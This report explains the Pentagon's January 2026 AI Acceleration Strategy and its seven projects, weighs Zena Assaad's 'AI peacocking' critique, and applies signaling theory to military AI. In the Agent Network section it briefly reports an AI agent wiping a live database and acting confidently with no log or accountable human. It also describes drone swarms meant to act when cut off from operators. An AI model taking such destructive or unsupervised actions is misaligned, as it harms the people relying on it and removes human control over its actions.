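# The "AI peacocking" critique of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy

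## What did the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy order?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, issued a six-page memorandum directing the American military to become an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon announced it three days later as its AI Acceleration Strategy. Hegseth defended the strategy by saying that potential adversaries were already running an arms race. Later that month Zena Assaad of the Australian National University argued in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, that the strategy was "AI peacocking". Assaad uses the term for loud public signalling of AI adoption and leadership that obscures how unreliable the systems are. The memorandum's orders are duller and much more specific than the publicity.

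Two name changes can confuse readers of the sources. President Trump renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War by executive order in 2025. Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a formal change also requires an act of Congress. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which carries out most of the strategy, is now called the Super Intelligence Office because Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence".

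### The memorandum, the press release and the speech

The orders are in the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the heads of its agencies and the combatant commanders, most of whom run US operations in a region such as the Indo-Pacific. The public text omits a classified annex. Two companion memoranda carry the same date. In one, Hegseth broke up Advana, the department's overgrown data platform. In the other, he put the innovation offices under a single chief technology officer, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to defense contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, is a readable summary of all three memoranda.

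The Department of War's boldest phrase that week, a promise to "establish the United States as the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", comes from its 12 January press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, not from the memorandum. In the memorandum, Hegseth used the term "AI-first", by which he meant that people should ask how they would have designed their workflows and operational concepts if current AI had existed at the time, and then reinvent them accordingly. That instruction concerns the department's own work, whereas "undisputed" is a claim about how the United States will compare with everyone else, and the department gave no measure for it. Hegseth still used the phrase "Military AI Dominance" five times in the memorandum and assumed that the United States already leads.

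Also on 12 January, Hegseth spoke at the Texas launch site of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The line about a "wartime arms race" comes from this speech, which the department published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Much of the speech follows the memorandum, but Hegseth went further in places. He threatened to reassign or dismiss officials who hold back data, and promised quarterly "force on force combat labs" with AI-coordinated swarms. The memorandum names no commercial model, but Hegseth announced that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, would join the department's AI platform "later this month". Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department announced Grok's arrival on 31 August.

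The department had released AI strategies before. The Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) announced one in February 2019, and Clark's *DOD releases AI adoption strategy* (2023) reported the release of its successor on 2 November 2023. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the new strategy shares much with the 2023 one, above all the push to adopt commercial frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time), but is much more specific about the means.

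### What the department means by "AI"

Both the memorandum and the speech use "AI" for very different kinds of software. The oldest large example is Maven, the military's main AI targeting program, which began in 2017 with computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to Congress in May 2026, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said that intelligence analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers built models that scanned the feeds and flagged objects of interest for an analyst, who still had to look at them (Stanley, 2026).

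Language models, the software behind chatbots such as Gemini and Grok, learn from vast amounts of text to produce text or code. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the narrow systems the Pentagon has used for years do one task and stay fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner, in *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, a job that usually takes nine to twelve months. An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task of several steps without a new instruction at each one.

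The other two terms, decision support system and autonomous weapon, describe who makes the decision, regardless of the technique used. A decision support system gives a human recommendations, such as a ranked list of targets, and the human chooses. Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both could use the same object detector, but a detection that adds a target to a commander's list in a decision support system can trigger an attack in an autonomous weapon.

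A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. American officers commonly list six: find, fix (establish the exact location), track, target, engage and assess. Kane and Chaudhry explain that military doctrine requires human checks before a commander approves a strike: staff must positively identify the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians against military necessity and obtain a legal review. Computer vision mostly speeds up the early steps, decision support helps with the decisions in the middle, and an autonomous weapon can carry the sequence nearly to its end.

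### The seven pace-setting projects

The strategy centers on seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael. The memorandum describes each project in a sentence or less. Later documents give more detail on some but not others.

Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. When the memorandum came out, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* speculated that this might mean AI-run defense against missiles and drones. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), a call for proposals dated 16 March, gives the details. CDAO wanted swarms of at least four small drones, with software that could control aircraft from several makers. The swarms should be able to complete a mission on their own when communications were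 poor or jammed. The missions include reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", a short form of the kill chain. Trials take place every quarter, and the aim is to have complete packages of drones, software and tactics ready for units within 90 days. Of the seven projects, this one comes closest to an autonomous weapon. CDAO also specified "meaningful human command", but this will be hard to exercise over drones that an enemy has cut off from their operators.

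Agent Network is a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Andrew Mapes, CDAO's second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the agents would go into command systems such as the Maven Smart System. Indo-Pacific Command co-leads the project. CDAO plans to develop a common framework first and to have "initial targeting agents" within the first year.

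Ender's Foundry is a simulation project named after *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about children who train for war in simulations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, is carrying it out through a program called DISCORD. DARPA's *DISCORD* describes a planned "tactics engine" that would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and offer commanders a range of strategies, because a single optimized answer would be easier for an enemy to predict.

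On the intelligence side, Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence, meaning knowledge of an enemy's equipment, into usable capabilities faster. The memorandum's slogan is "intel into weapons in hours not years". Because a missile can't be built in hours, Breaking Defense more plausibly read this as rapidly updating the software and data files of existing weapons to counter newly discovered enemy technology. Project Grant is the vaguest of the seven projects. Its stated purpose is to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", and Mapes used almost the same words to describe it months later. Defense One took this to mean more flexible planning of where forces go, but the role of AI in the project remains unclear.

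The remaining two projects serve the department's everyday work. GenAI.mil gives personnel access to commercial generative models. Under the memorandum, it is to cover three million people and all classification levels. The department had already launched it in December 2025, before the strategy was issued, with Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Enterprise Agents is to produce a "playbook" for quickly and securely building AI agents for back-office tasks.

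Hegseth also ordered every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity to pick at least three projects of its own to "fast-follow," or imitate, the seven. CDAO was to rank them all by speed and impact.

### The orders to the whole department

Much of the memorandum concerns how the department should buy, approve and pay for AI in general. Its main idea is that "speed wins." Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," but he did not define "alignment," and the text leaves its meaning unclear. In AI research, the word means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting some misbehaving software in order to move faster. But in the speech, the same point follows a complaint about slow committees, so he may have meant agreement among offices.

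The order with the shortest deadline requires CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this becomes a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that updates its military version slowly would be at a disadvantage however good its model was. Hegseth did not say what checks should take place during those 30 days.

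The memorandum lists testing as a "blocker", along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and the authority to operate, which is the official finding that a system is secure enough for a government network. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that a single such authorization takes twelve to eighteen months. Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Michael and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the department made for itself. The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law, including those on testing.

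Hegseth's orders on data mostly enforced an existing policy. The department's "data decrees" of May 2021 already required its components to list their data and make it accessible. CDAO can now order the release of any departmental data to a cleared user with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

CDAO must also measure how fast the pace-setting projects deploy their products, how much people use AI systems and what "mission impact" the systems have. The department will decide which AI efforts get resources, and which to drop, based "principally" on the usage and impact figures. Military exercises that do not "meaningfully" incorporate AI face a budget review. Hegseth left CDAO to define mission impact, which is harder to measure than usage. The memorandum has no explicit measure of how often a system is wrong.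 The nearest thing is a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", which CDAO must apply when it buys models. Hegseth introduced those in a passage against diversity policies and "ideological 'tuning'", so they may have little to do with accuracy, such as whether a model can distinguish a tank from a truck.

The memorandum also requires every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language, which lets the department use the product for anything the law permits, even where the vendor's own policy forbids it. Holland & Knight warned contractors that this would create tension with common commercial safety guardrails. A dispute soon followed with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which insisted on limits on fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Defense One reads the clause as holding AI only to the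 legal standard that applies to any use of force, rather than to a special, higher standard of "meaningful human control". But Hegseth did not explicitly withdraw that higher standard, and different commanders could reasonably draw different conclusions. The memorandum does not mention ethics, and it directs CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it.

### The deadlines

Counted from 9 January 2026, the dated orders fall as follows.

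| Time allowed | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 February 2026 | Three or more fast-follow projects from each military department, command and agency; data catalogs delivered to CDAO; equivalent access routes for intelligence data; an AI Integration Lead named by each service chief and combatant commander |
| 60 days | 10 March 2026 | AI hiring and talent plans from each component, with a decision on them within a further 30 days |
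| 90 days | 9 April 2026 | Benchmarks for model objectivity |
| 180 days | 8 July 2026 | "Any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services |
| Six months | 9 July 2026 | First demonstration of each pace-setting project by the military users meant to adopt it |

The July demonstrations are the only item here that would show a working product, and Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that date. Most of the other items call for a plan, a list, an appointment or a clause. In the speech, Hegseth also gave CDAO 30 days to define its measures of deployment speed, a task for which the memorandum sets no deadline. Several of the most important orders have no starting date in either text, including the Barrier Removal Board's first meeting, the usage and impact measures that are meant to guide funding, and the arrangement with AI companies on which the 30-day rule for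 new models depends.

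## What does the "AI peacocking" critique argue, and does it read the strategy correctly?

Assaad's article appeared in The Conversation on 21 January 2026, twelve days after Hegseth signed the memorandum. Assaad is an associate professor of engineering who, according to the Australian National University, studied aerospace engineering and completed a doctorate on decision making under uncertainty. Much of her research concerns the safety of human-machine teams, in which people share a task with an autonomous system. She did some of this research with the military. The Australian Army Research Centre, where she held a fellowship, lists two contributions by her, *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* and *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms*, and both titles could describe problems that Swarm Forge has to solve. She argues as a safety engineer that the Pentagon is announcing systems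 before anyone has shown that they are fit for service. She does not object to military AI as such.

### The argument, step by step

The article's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The strategy treats AI as the answer to every problem.
2. AI performs worse in practice than its marketing suggests.
3. The label "AI" bundles together technologies that are very unlike one another.
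4. Fear of falling behind drives militaries to adopt AI.
5. Therefore the military will field brittle systems, which work in familiar conditions and break down in new ones, and these will fail in a crisis at a cost in civilian lives.

The claims about performance and fear are both empirical. Assaad supports the one about performance with an MIT study of AI in business and a comparison with the dotcom bubble. The one about fear is harder to check because it concerns motives. Whether the strategy treats AI as a cure-all is a matter of interpretation. Few people would dispute that "AI" is a loose label, since Hegseth himself used it for both drone swarms and office chatbots.

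The conclusion depends on two premises, that the AI systems perform poorly and that fear makes the military hurry. Both are needed, because a military obsessed with AI could avoid harming civilians by mistake if its systems worked, and one with unreliable systems could keep them in the laboratory if it felt no pressure to hurry. But armed forces normally test equipment before they use it, so the argument also needs the premise that the hurry will weaken the testing.

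Assaad set out her standard a few weeks later in Just Security's *Artificial Urgency*, written after a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI. She repeated the charge of "AI peacocking" and called for "technical integrity", meaning that a system is fit for service, safe and compliant with regulations. Slow military procurement exists partly to verify this, she argues, so a shorter process leaves fewer chances to catch a bad system. Hegseth's memorandum gives her some support because it lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, though it doesn't prove that anyone has skipped a test.

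The point that "AI" is a loose label also weakens the argument it is meant to support. If "AI" covers unlike technologies, the failure of chatbots in offices is weak evidence about the object detectors Maven has used since 2017. Assaad's examples of AI in the Just Security article are ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, while her example of harm is targeting software. To be consistent, she would have to show the shortfall separately for each technology the Pentagon plans to use.

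An episode of Assaad's podcast, summarized in the AI Now Institute's *Why Human Control Isn’t Enough in Military AI with Heidy Khlaaf*, offers a better general reason to expect a shortfall. Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, and Assaad distinguish a model's accuracy, which is a narrow test score, from how the whole system performs in use. A detector may do very well on test images and still contribute to a wrong strike because the target database is out of date, or because people accept the machine's recommendation without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. These problems can arise with any technique, but they don't show how large the shortfall would be.

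### Is AI the answer to everything?

Assaad overstated the role the strategy gives AI. In *Artificial Urgency* she wrote that it "claims AI is the singular method" for making the military more lethal and efficient. Hegseth did not claim this, and in the same memorandum he told the department to keep pushing its six "Critical Technology Areas", only one of which is applied AI. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, his May testimony to a House subcommittee, Michael (2026) listed the others as biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum technology, directed-energy weapons and hypersonic missiles. Some of those programs use AI, but AI is not the main technology in, for example, a laser that shoots down drones.

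A weaker version of the charge is still valid, because Hegseth tied funding to usage and impact figures and threatened the budgets of exercises that leave AI out. An officer who tries a model, finds it unreliable and goes back to the old method lowers the usage figure. The impact figure might show that the officer was right, depending on how the department defines it. But Hegseth assigned nobody to find out which jobs people do better without AI, and he gave commanders a financial reason not to look into it.

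### The three million

Assaad asked in The Conversation why "three million civilian Americans" need military AI, but this misreads the Department of War memorandum. Hegseth wrote of "our three million civilian and military personnel", meaning the department's own workforce, much of it in uniform. "Military AI" is also misleading, because the passage is about GenAI.mil. Michael told Congress that people were using it to draft reports and letters, write and debug code, and find "creative solutions to complex operational problems".

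So the picture of military AI spreading through the civilian population is wrong. It is still reasonable to ask why the entire workforce needs these models. Hegseth's answer was "democratizing AI experimentation," which means giving everyone the tool and letting them discover what it is good for. That seems sensible for drafting letters, where a bad answer does little harm and the writer can usually spot it. But it also closely resembles something Assaad criticized at the summit, where speakers kept recommending "AI solutions" without defining the problem.

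Michael's evidence for the platform's value mostly showed that people had tried it. He counted more than 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in five months, or about 46 prompts per user. His one detailed example was the XVIII Airborne Corps's six-week effort to write operations orders with AI. He said nine writers produced a complete order for an exercise; such orders can run to more than 2,000 pages. He put the usual time at six to nine months, while the Washington Examiner's official had said nine to twelve. The time saved may well be real, but Michael claimed a large speed gain without a consistent baseline or any measure of the order's quality, which makes it a fair small-scale example of what Assaad means by peacocking.

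The example also shows why the correction doesn't make GenAI.mil harmless. An operations order tells units what to do, so a mistake in one could matter far more than a mistake in a letter. Michael added that the department had just signed agreements with eight companies to bring AI to its Secret and Top Secret networks. This will bring the same sort of model that edits letters much closer to military plans.

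### Which project turns intelligence into targets?

Assaad's other error concerns Open Arsenal, whose "intel into weapons" slogan she linked to Israel's use of AI to pick targets in Gaza. The slogan is about developing military equipment, not choosing whom to bomb, though it is easy to misread on its own. The first half of Hegseth's sentence refers to the "TechINT-to-capability development pipeline", and TechINT, or technical intelligence, concerns equipment rather than people. If an enemy fields a new radar, for example, engineers might use what they learn about it to update a jammer.

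Officials have added very little to that sentence. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office repeats it almost word for word on its website, which lists the project under intelligence rather than warfighting and illustrates it with a munition on a workbench. The picture fits the interpretation that Open Arsenal is about building and modifying weapons.

Her objection to haste still applies to Open Arsenal, even though the comparison with Gaza doesn't. If engineers can change a weapon's software within hours, testers may have only hours to check the change, and a faulty update could make the weapon misidentify objects. The seriousness of this risk depends on what the project changes, because a new entry in a library of radar signals is much easier to check than a new guidance program.

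Agent Network would have been a much better example for Assaad than Open Arsenal, because it actually is a pipeline from intelligence to targets and the department promotes it for its speed. It was already in the January memorandum, two items above Open Arsenal, and Hegseth extended its scope there to "kill chain execution". According to the Department of War's June launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department calls traditional targeting, by contrast, a "slow process".

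The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision to a commander. It also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The first assurance only partly addresses Assaad's concern, because she isn't worried only about machines that fire by themselves. The Israeli systems she cites are decision support systems, like Agent Network. The assurance also depends on what counts as selecting a target. If agents sift thousands of reports and show a commander five options, the commander makes the final choice, but software has already discarded everything else. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reported that the agents would also support "predictive targeting". That could mean estimating where a missile launcher will drive next or guessing who is a fighter, and the second would be much more dangerous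 for civilians.

Tucker's Defense One report on the launch included some outside doubts about agents, which vary in quality. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, raised the most technical one. He wrote in July 2025 that agents can be given tasks that require more computation than a language model can perform. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word). The time-hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science, establishes that some problems need more steps than a given limit allows. Sikka argued that if a task needs more steps than the model can perform, the model will produce something false. This is correct within limits, but a model can use more tokens on a hard problem, and an agent can use ordinary software for calculations. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating how often Agent Network will be wrong.

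Two plainer remarks in the same report support Assaad's case better. Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits The Agent Times, thinks the speed of agents is "not hype" and has watched them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But he pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database, and said the danger was a "confident" agent with no log and no human responsible for the decision. A Defense Department intelligence security official, who does not work directly on Agent Network, was enthusiastic about staff building their own agents. But the same official called tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible, which makes the department's promise of oversight harder to rely on.

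The comparison with Gaza holds if Agent Network replaces Open Arsenal as the example, because the Pentagon is building Agent Network for the same job as the Israeli tool. This doesn't prove the prediction, though. Whether using it leads to civilians being killed by mistake will also depend on the rules, the data and the time American officers have for checking, all of which could differ from the Israeli case.

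### How can a display be dangerous?

Assaad calls the strategy a display but also predicts that it will lead to deaths, which looks inconsistent. If the department were only showing off, its AI couldn't misidentify anyone. For the prediction to come true, commanders would have to rely on real AI systems.

Assaad's two claims can both be true only if the department puts a system into service that is less reliable than the publicity suggests. If the department announced a targeting agent that it never built, the bluff might waste money or alarm a rival, but the agent would never put a school on a target list. If it fielded an agent that worked exactly as advertised, the publicity might be vulgar, but it would not mislead anyone.

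On this reading, the ample evidence that the department is using AI does not refute Assaad. In September, Graham (2026) reported, citing the Pentagon's top AI official, that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. The command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI systems helped his forces sift through vast amounts of data "in seconds", as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. This evidence shows that the strategy is more than show, but it doesn't establish how often the systems are wrong, and Assaad's case depends on that.

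In *Artificial Urgency*, Assaad goes further and argues that the display is a cause of the danger. States boast about adopting AI, and companies market it as a miracle technology. Other militaries then fear losing an advantage, so they shorten procurement, leave less time to verify that systems are safe, and send weak ones into operations. She had a good example of the push for faster procurement from the summit, where members of the opening panel recommended a much shorter process even though the meeting was about responsible AI.

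The first step of the argument fits the United States less well. If boasting frightens its audience, American boasting should make China hurry, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon is hurrying. Assaad's argument requires the Americans to be reacting to claims made by rival states or by the companies that sell them AI. She blames the companies' marketing, and Hegseth's admiration for Silicon Valley's pace makes that plausible. But she also calls the fear of falling behind "fabricated", which is a much stronger claim. She would need evidence about what rivals have built to support it, because marketing can exaggerate a real race.

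Other writers have noticed that the strategy serves both to strengthen the military and to impress an audience. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's own National Defense University, describes American leadership in AI as both a "force multiplier" and an "external signaling mechanism", and does not present this as a problem. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, also see both purposes, but they think the publicity is for American taxpayers, whose money the Pentagon wants. Assaad writes mostly about the effect on other militaries. The difference matters because publicity intended to win a larger budget can succeed even if foreign militaries don't believe it.

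The clearest piece of showmanship came ten months after her article. On 18 November the department announced that it was renaming CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo, web address and social media accounts. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reprinted the announcement, in which Stanley called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said that his office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Trump had ordered the new terminology, so the name reveals little about the office's own judgment. But Vincent reported that experts were urging the office to share more information with the public, as CDAO used to do. Taking a grander name while sharing less information comes very close to peacocking as Assaad defines it, because her definition requires the noise to obscure something.

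### Assaad's later version

Assaad has since changed the argument in a way that matters more than either misreading. In *Data, Decisions, and Death*, an essay for the Arab Reform Initiative that discusses the wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, she writes that AI amplified existing failures but did not cause the high civilian death tolls. Commanders decide how many civilian deaths they will accept in a strike, whatever technology they use. AI produces targets faster, so analysts have less time to verify each one and less opportunity to correct for confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that fits what one already believes.

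In the January argument, civilians die because brittle systems fail. In the later one, they can die even when the software works as designed, because people approve its recommendations too quickly or under rules that permit too much harm. Her later argument is harder to dismiss by pointing to better models. It also makes "peacocking" less important to the diagnosis, since a department could describe a fast and accurate system honestly and still use it badly.

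Assaad goes too far when she concludes that better accuracy and less bias "will not reduce civilian harm" because AI is "only half of the problem". Fixing half of a problem should usually help. She cites a school in Iran that American forces bombed because, she says, their data still listed it as a military site. Current data might have saved the people inside, even under the same doctrine and commanders. Elsewhere in the essay she accepts that better verification could make misidentification less likely if policies and operational practice also change, which is more defensible. From that position she could also ask the department a sharper question about Agent Network, namely how long an officer will spend checking each option. The June announcement gives only the time the software needs to produce one.

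## How can a display of AI strength be told from a real change?

Outsiders can't examine most of the Pentagon's AI because the department keeps its important systems and their results secret, so they have to judge the AI's quality from what officials say and do. Economists, biologists and political scientists study this kind of problem as signaling. Their basic answer is that a boast is evidence of strength only if a weaker party would lose too much by making it.

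### What makes a signal believable

The classic model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), describes an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In Spence's numerical example, some people produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and the employer wants to pay them accordingly. Education adds nothing to anyone's output, but each unit of it costs the less productive people 1, in money and effort, and the more productive people 0.5. Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Only the more productive people will get that much education, because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the less productive would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education.

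Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort the applicants equally well, and a stricter one only raises costs for the good ones. But the sorting depends on the difference in costs. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A military that wants a reputation for strong AI faces a similar calculation. Suppose being believed strong is worth 10 units of resources to it. Passing a hard trial under independent testers would take a capable military 4 units, mostly in staff time. It would take an incapable one 12, because it would have to tune its systems to the trial and hide their faults. A lavish parade of drones would take either military 8 units, and a press release would take 0.1.

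| Signal | Cost if capable | Cost if incapable | Net gain if capable | Net gain if incapable | Who would send it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard independent trial | 4 | 12 | 6 | −2 | Only the capable |
| Drone parade | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Press release | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | Both |

Only the trial shows whether a military is capable. The parade costs a capable military twice as much as the trial, but observers can't learn from it whether the military is capable, because an incapable one would hold it too. The press release is what economists call cheap talk. The gains also depend on the audience believing the signal, and an audience that realizes anyone would issue the press release will ignore it.

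The figures are invented, but they show how easily a signal can stop being honest. The trial separates the two militaries only while the reputation is worth more than 4 and less than 12. If a crisis raised its value to 15, the incapable military would gain 3 by cheating, and passing would no longer be strong evidence of capability.

### What does a peacock's tail prove?

Biologists developed their own theory of costly signals, and the peacock is its most famous example. Zahavi (1975) argued in *Mate Selection* that a long, brilliant tail makes a male easier for predators to see and catch, so only the best males can survive with one. A peahen that prefers such tails is choosing among males that have passed a test. Zahavi thought such handicaps were a simple way to "exclude bluff".

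In Zahavi's theory, the peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap. Assaad uses "peacocking" in the everyday sense of showing off, and she complains that the display hides poor quality. This is nearly the opposite meaning. The difference doesn't weaken her argument, but it means she can't use the biology to support it.

The biology is disputed. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, rejected Zahavi's explanation and concluded that the cost to an honest signaler is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. They argue that signals stay honest because cheats face a worse trade-off between costs and benefits.

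*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested this with 196 students in Budapest. Senders of high or low quality tried to win a resource worth 1,200 forints from a receiver who couldn't see which kind they were. In one version, high-quality senders received 100 forints for the strong signal and 300 for the weak one, so choosing the strong signal cost them 200. It cost low-quality senders 1,500, more than the prize. The signals were highly honest even though high-quality senders were paid to use the strong one. Across the nine versions of the game, the difference in trade-offs between the two kinds of sender affected honesty much more than how much honest senders paid.

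This is a laboratory game with small stakes, but it fits Spence's model and can help in judging the Pentagon. Spending is a poor guide by itself, because the Pentagon could spend a billion dollars on a bad system as easily as on a good one. Publishing an error rate costs almost nothing but could reveal far more, because it mainly hurts a department with a high error rate.

### Signals between states

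Spence took some of his terms from Robert Jervis's book on diplomacy, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis contrasted signals that a state can send "on the cheap" with indices, which are hard to fake because they take too many resources or are too much a part of what the state is. The promise of an "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force" is an easy signal to send. Going to war with AI is much closer to an index. Kane and Chaudhry describe AI as "at the heart of American warfighting" after Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, an impression that publicity alone could not create.

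Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilize troops, or tie their own hands by making a commitment that audiences at home will punish them for abandoning. In his models, leaders never bluff with either method. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning. In his model, which includes both effects, leaders can bluff. Countries likewise buy military AI partly to fight better, so even a large, visible investment doesn't rule out a bluff.

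Fearon's theory is about whether a state means what it says, not whether its equipment works. A leader can be sincerely committed to a system and spend heavily on it, and the system can still fail. "Real change" at the Pentagon could therefore mean that the department is serious about adopting AI, or that the AI it adopts is reliable. Evidence of seriousness is much easier to find, and people often mistake it for evidence of reliability.

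*Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this research to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it backed down or failed to deliver. Besides Fearon's two methods, it described installment costs and reducible costs. The sender bears installment costs over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems. It bears reducible costs upfront but may recover them later, as with investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect.

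Most of CSET's examples involve testing, verification, standards or restraint, and hardly any involve buying more AI, partly because CSET was mainly interested in how governments and companies can avoid misunderstandings, not in how they can look strong. But a public commitment to testing is also some evidence of strength, since a department with bad systems has more to lose from it. Hegseth weakened one of the better signals available to him when he listed test and evaluation among the "blockers".

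### Who is supposed to be impressed?

Zahavi noted that biologists can't always separate the features that attract mates from those that intimidate rivals. The effects of the Pentagon's publicity can be similarly hard to separate, because it reaches adversaries, Congress, AI companies and the department's own staff, and could achieve something different with each.

A display aimed at adversaries would be meant to deter them. If Chinese planners believed that American AI could find their ships within minutes, they might decide against an attack even if the software couldn't do it, so exaggeration could prevent a war. But nobody can credibly reveal private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it, a problem that Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* treats as central to the subject. The planners know that Hegseth would make the same claim if the systems were weak,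 so they may ignore it.

An exaggerated display of strength could do more harm if rivals believed it. A rival that overestimates American AI might hurry its own systems into service, or attack before the supposed advantage grows. Assaad describes another danger, that the exaggeration could mislead American commanders, who might rely on a tool because of its reputation.

CSET treats whether to "conceal or reveal" a capability as a real choice, because showing it to a rival may help the rival counter it. A military with an excellent detector could lose more by exposing it in a public trial than one with a poor detector, since it has more worth hiding. In the worked example, the trial was informative because a military with a poor detector had more to lose from it. The value of secrecy would narrow that difference and might even reverse it. Silence about a weapon is therefore weak evidence that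 the weapon doesn't work.

Allies may also be an audience for displays of AI strength. The Institute for National Strategic Studies essay describes American prominence in AI as a reference point for setting norms and for making allied forces' technology work together. It also warns that competitive pressure can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation. An ally that depends on American targeting software would presumably care more about how well the software had been evaluated than about American prominence in AI.

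Abou-Elias and Hartung see money as the aim of the publicity, and Congress controls that money. But its members can demand evidence that a foreign government can't, including classified test results, so they have less excuse for relying on a press release.

AI companies need to know whether the Pentagon will be a large and lasting customer before they build versions of their products for it. Contracts show them that the demand is real, though speeches can get their attention. The companies also contribute to the display of strength. CSET observes that matching messages from public and private leaders can make a commitment more credible, but the two may have different motives. A supplier's praise is weak evidence of quality because the supplier profits from it whether or not it is deserved.

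Words alone can have the most effect on the department's own staff. Számadó and colleagues cite the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want similar things. An officer who wants to try an AI tool, but fears that nobody senior will approve, learns from Hegseth's memorandum that there is support at the top. If enough officers respond, the claim to be "AI-first" becomes partly true because he made it.

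Staff also send signals upward, and the strategy may have created a bad one by requiring offices to name three fast-follow projects. An office with good ideas and an office with a relabeled old database can both do this with little effort. Spence described equilibria like this, in which everyone meets a requirement, so meeting it doesn't distinguish them. Hegseth would learn very little from the length of his project list about which of his organizations can use AI.

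### How analysts read the strategy

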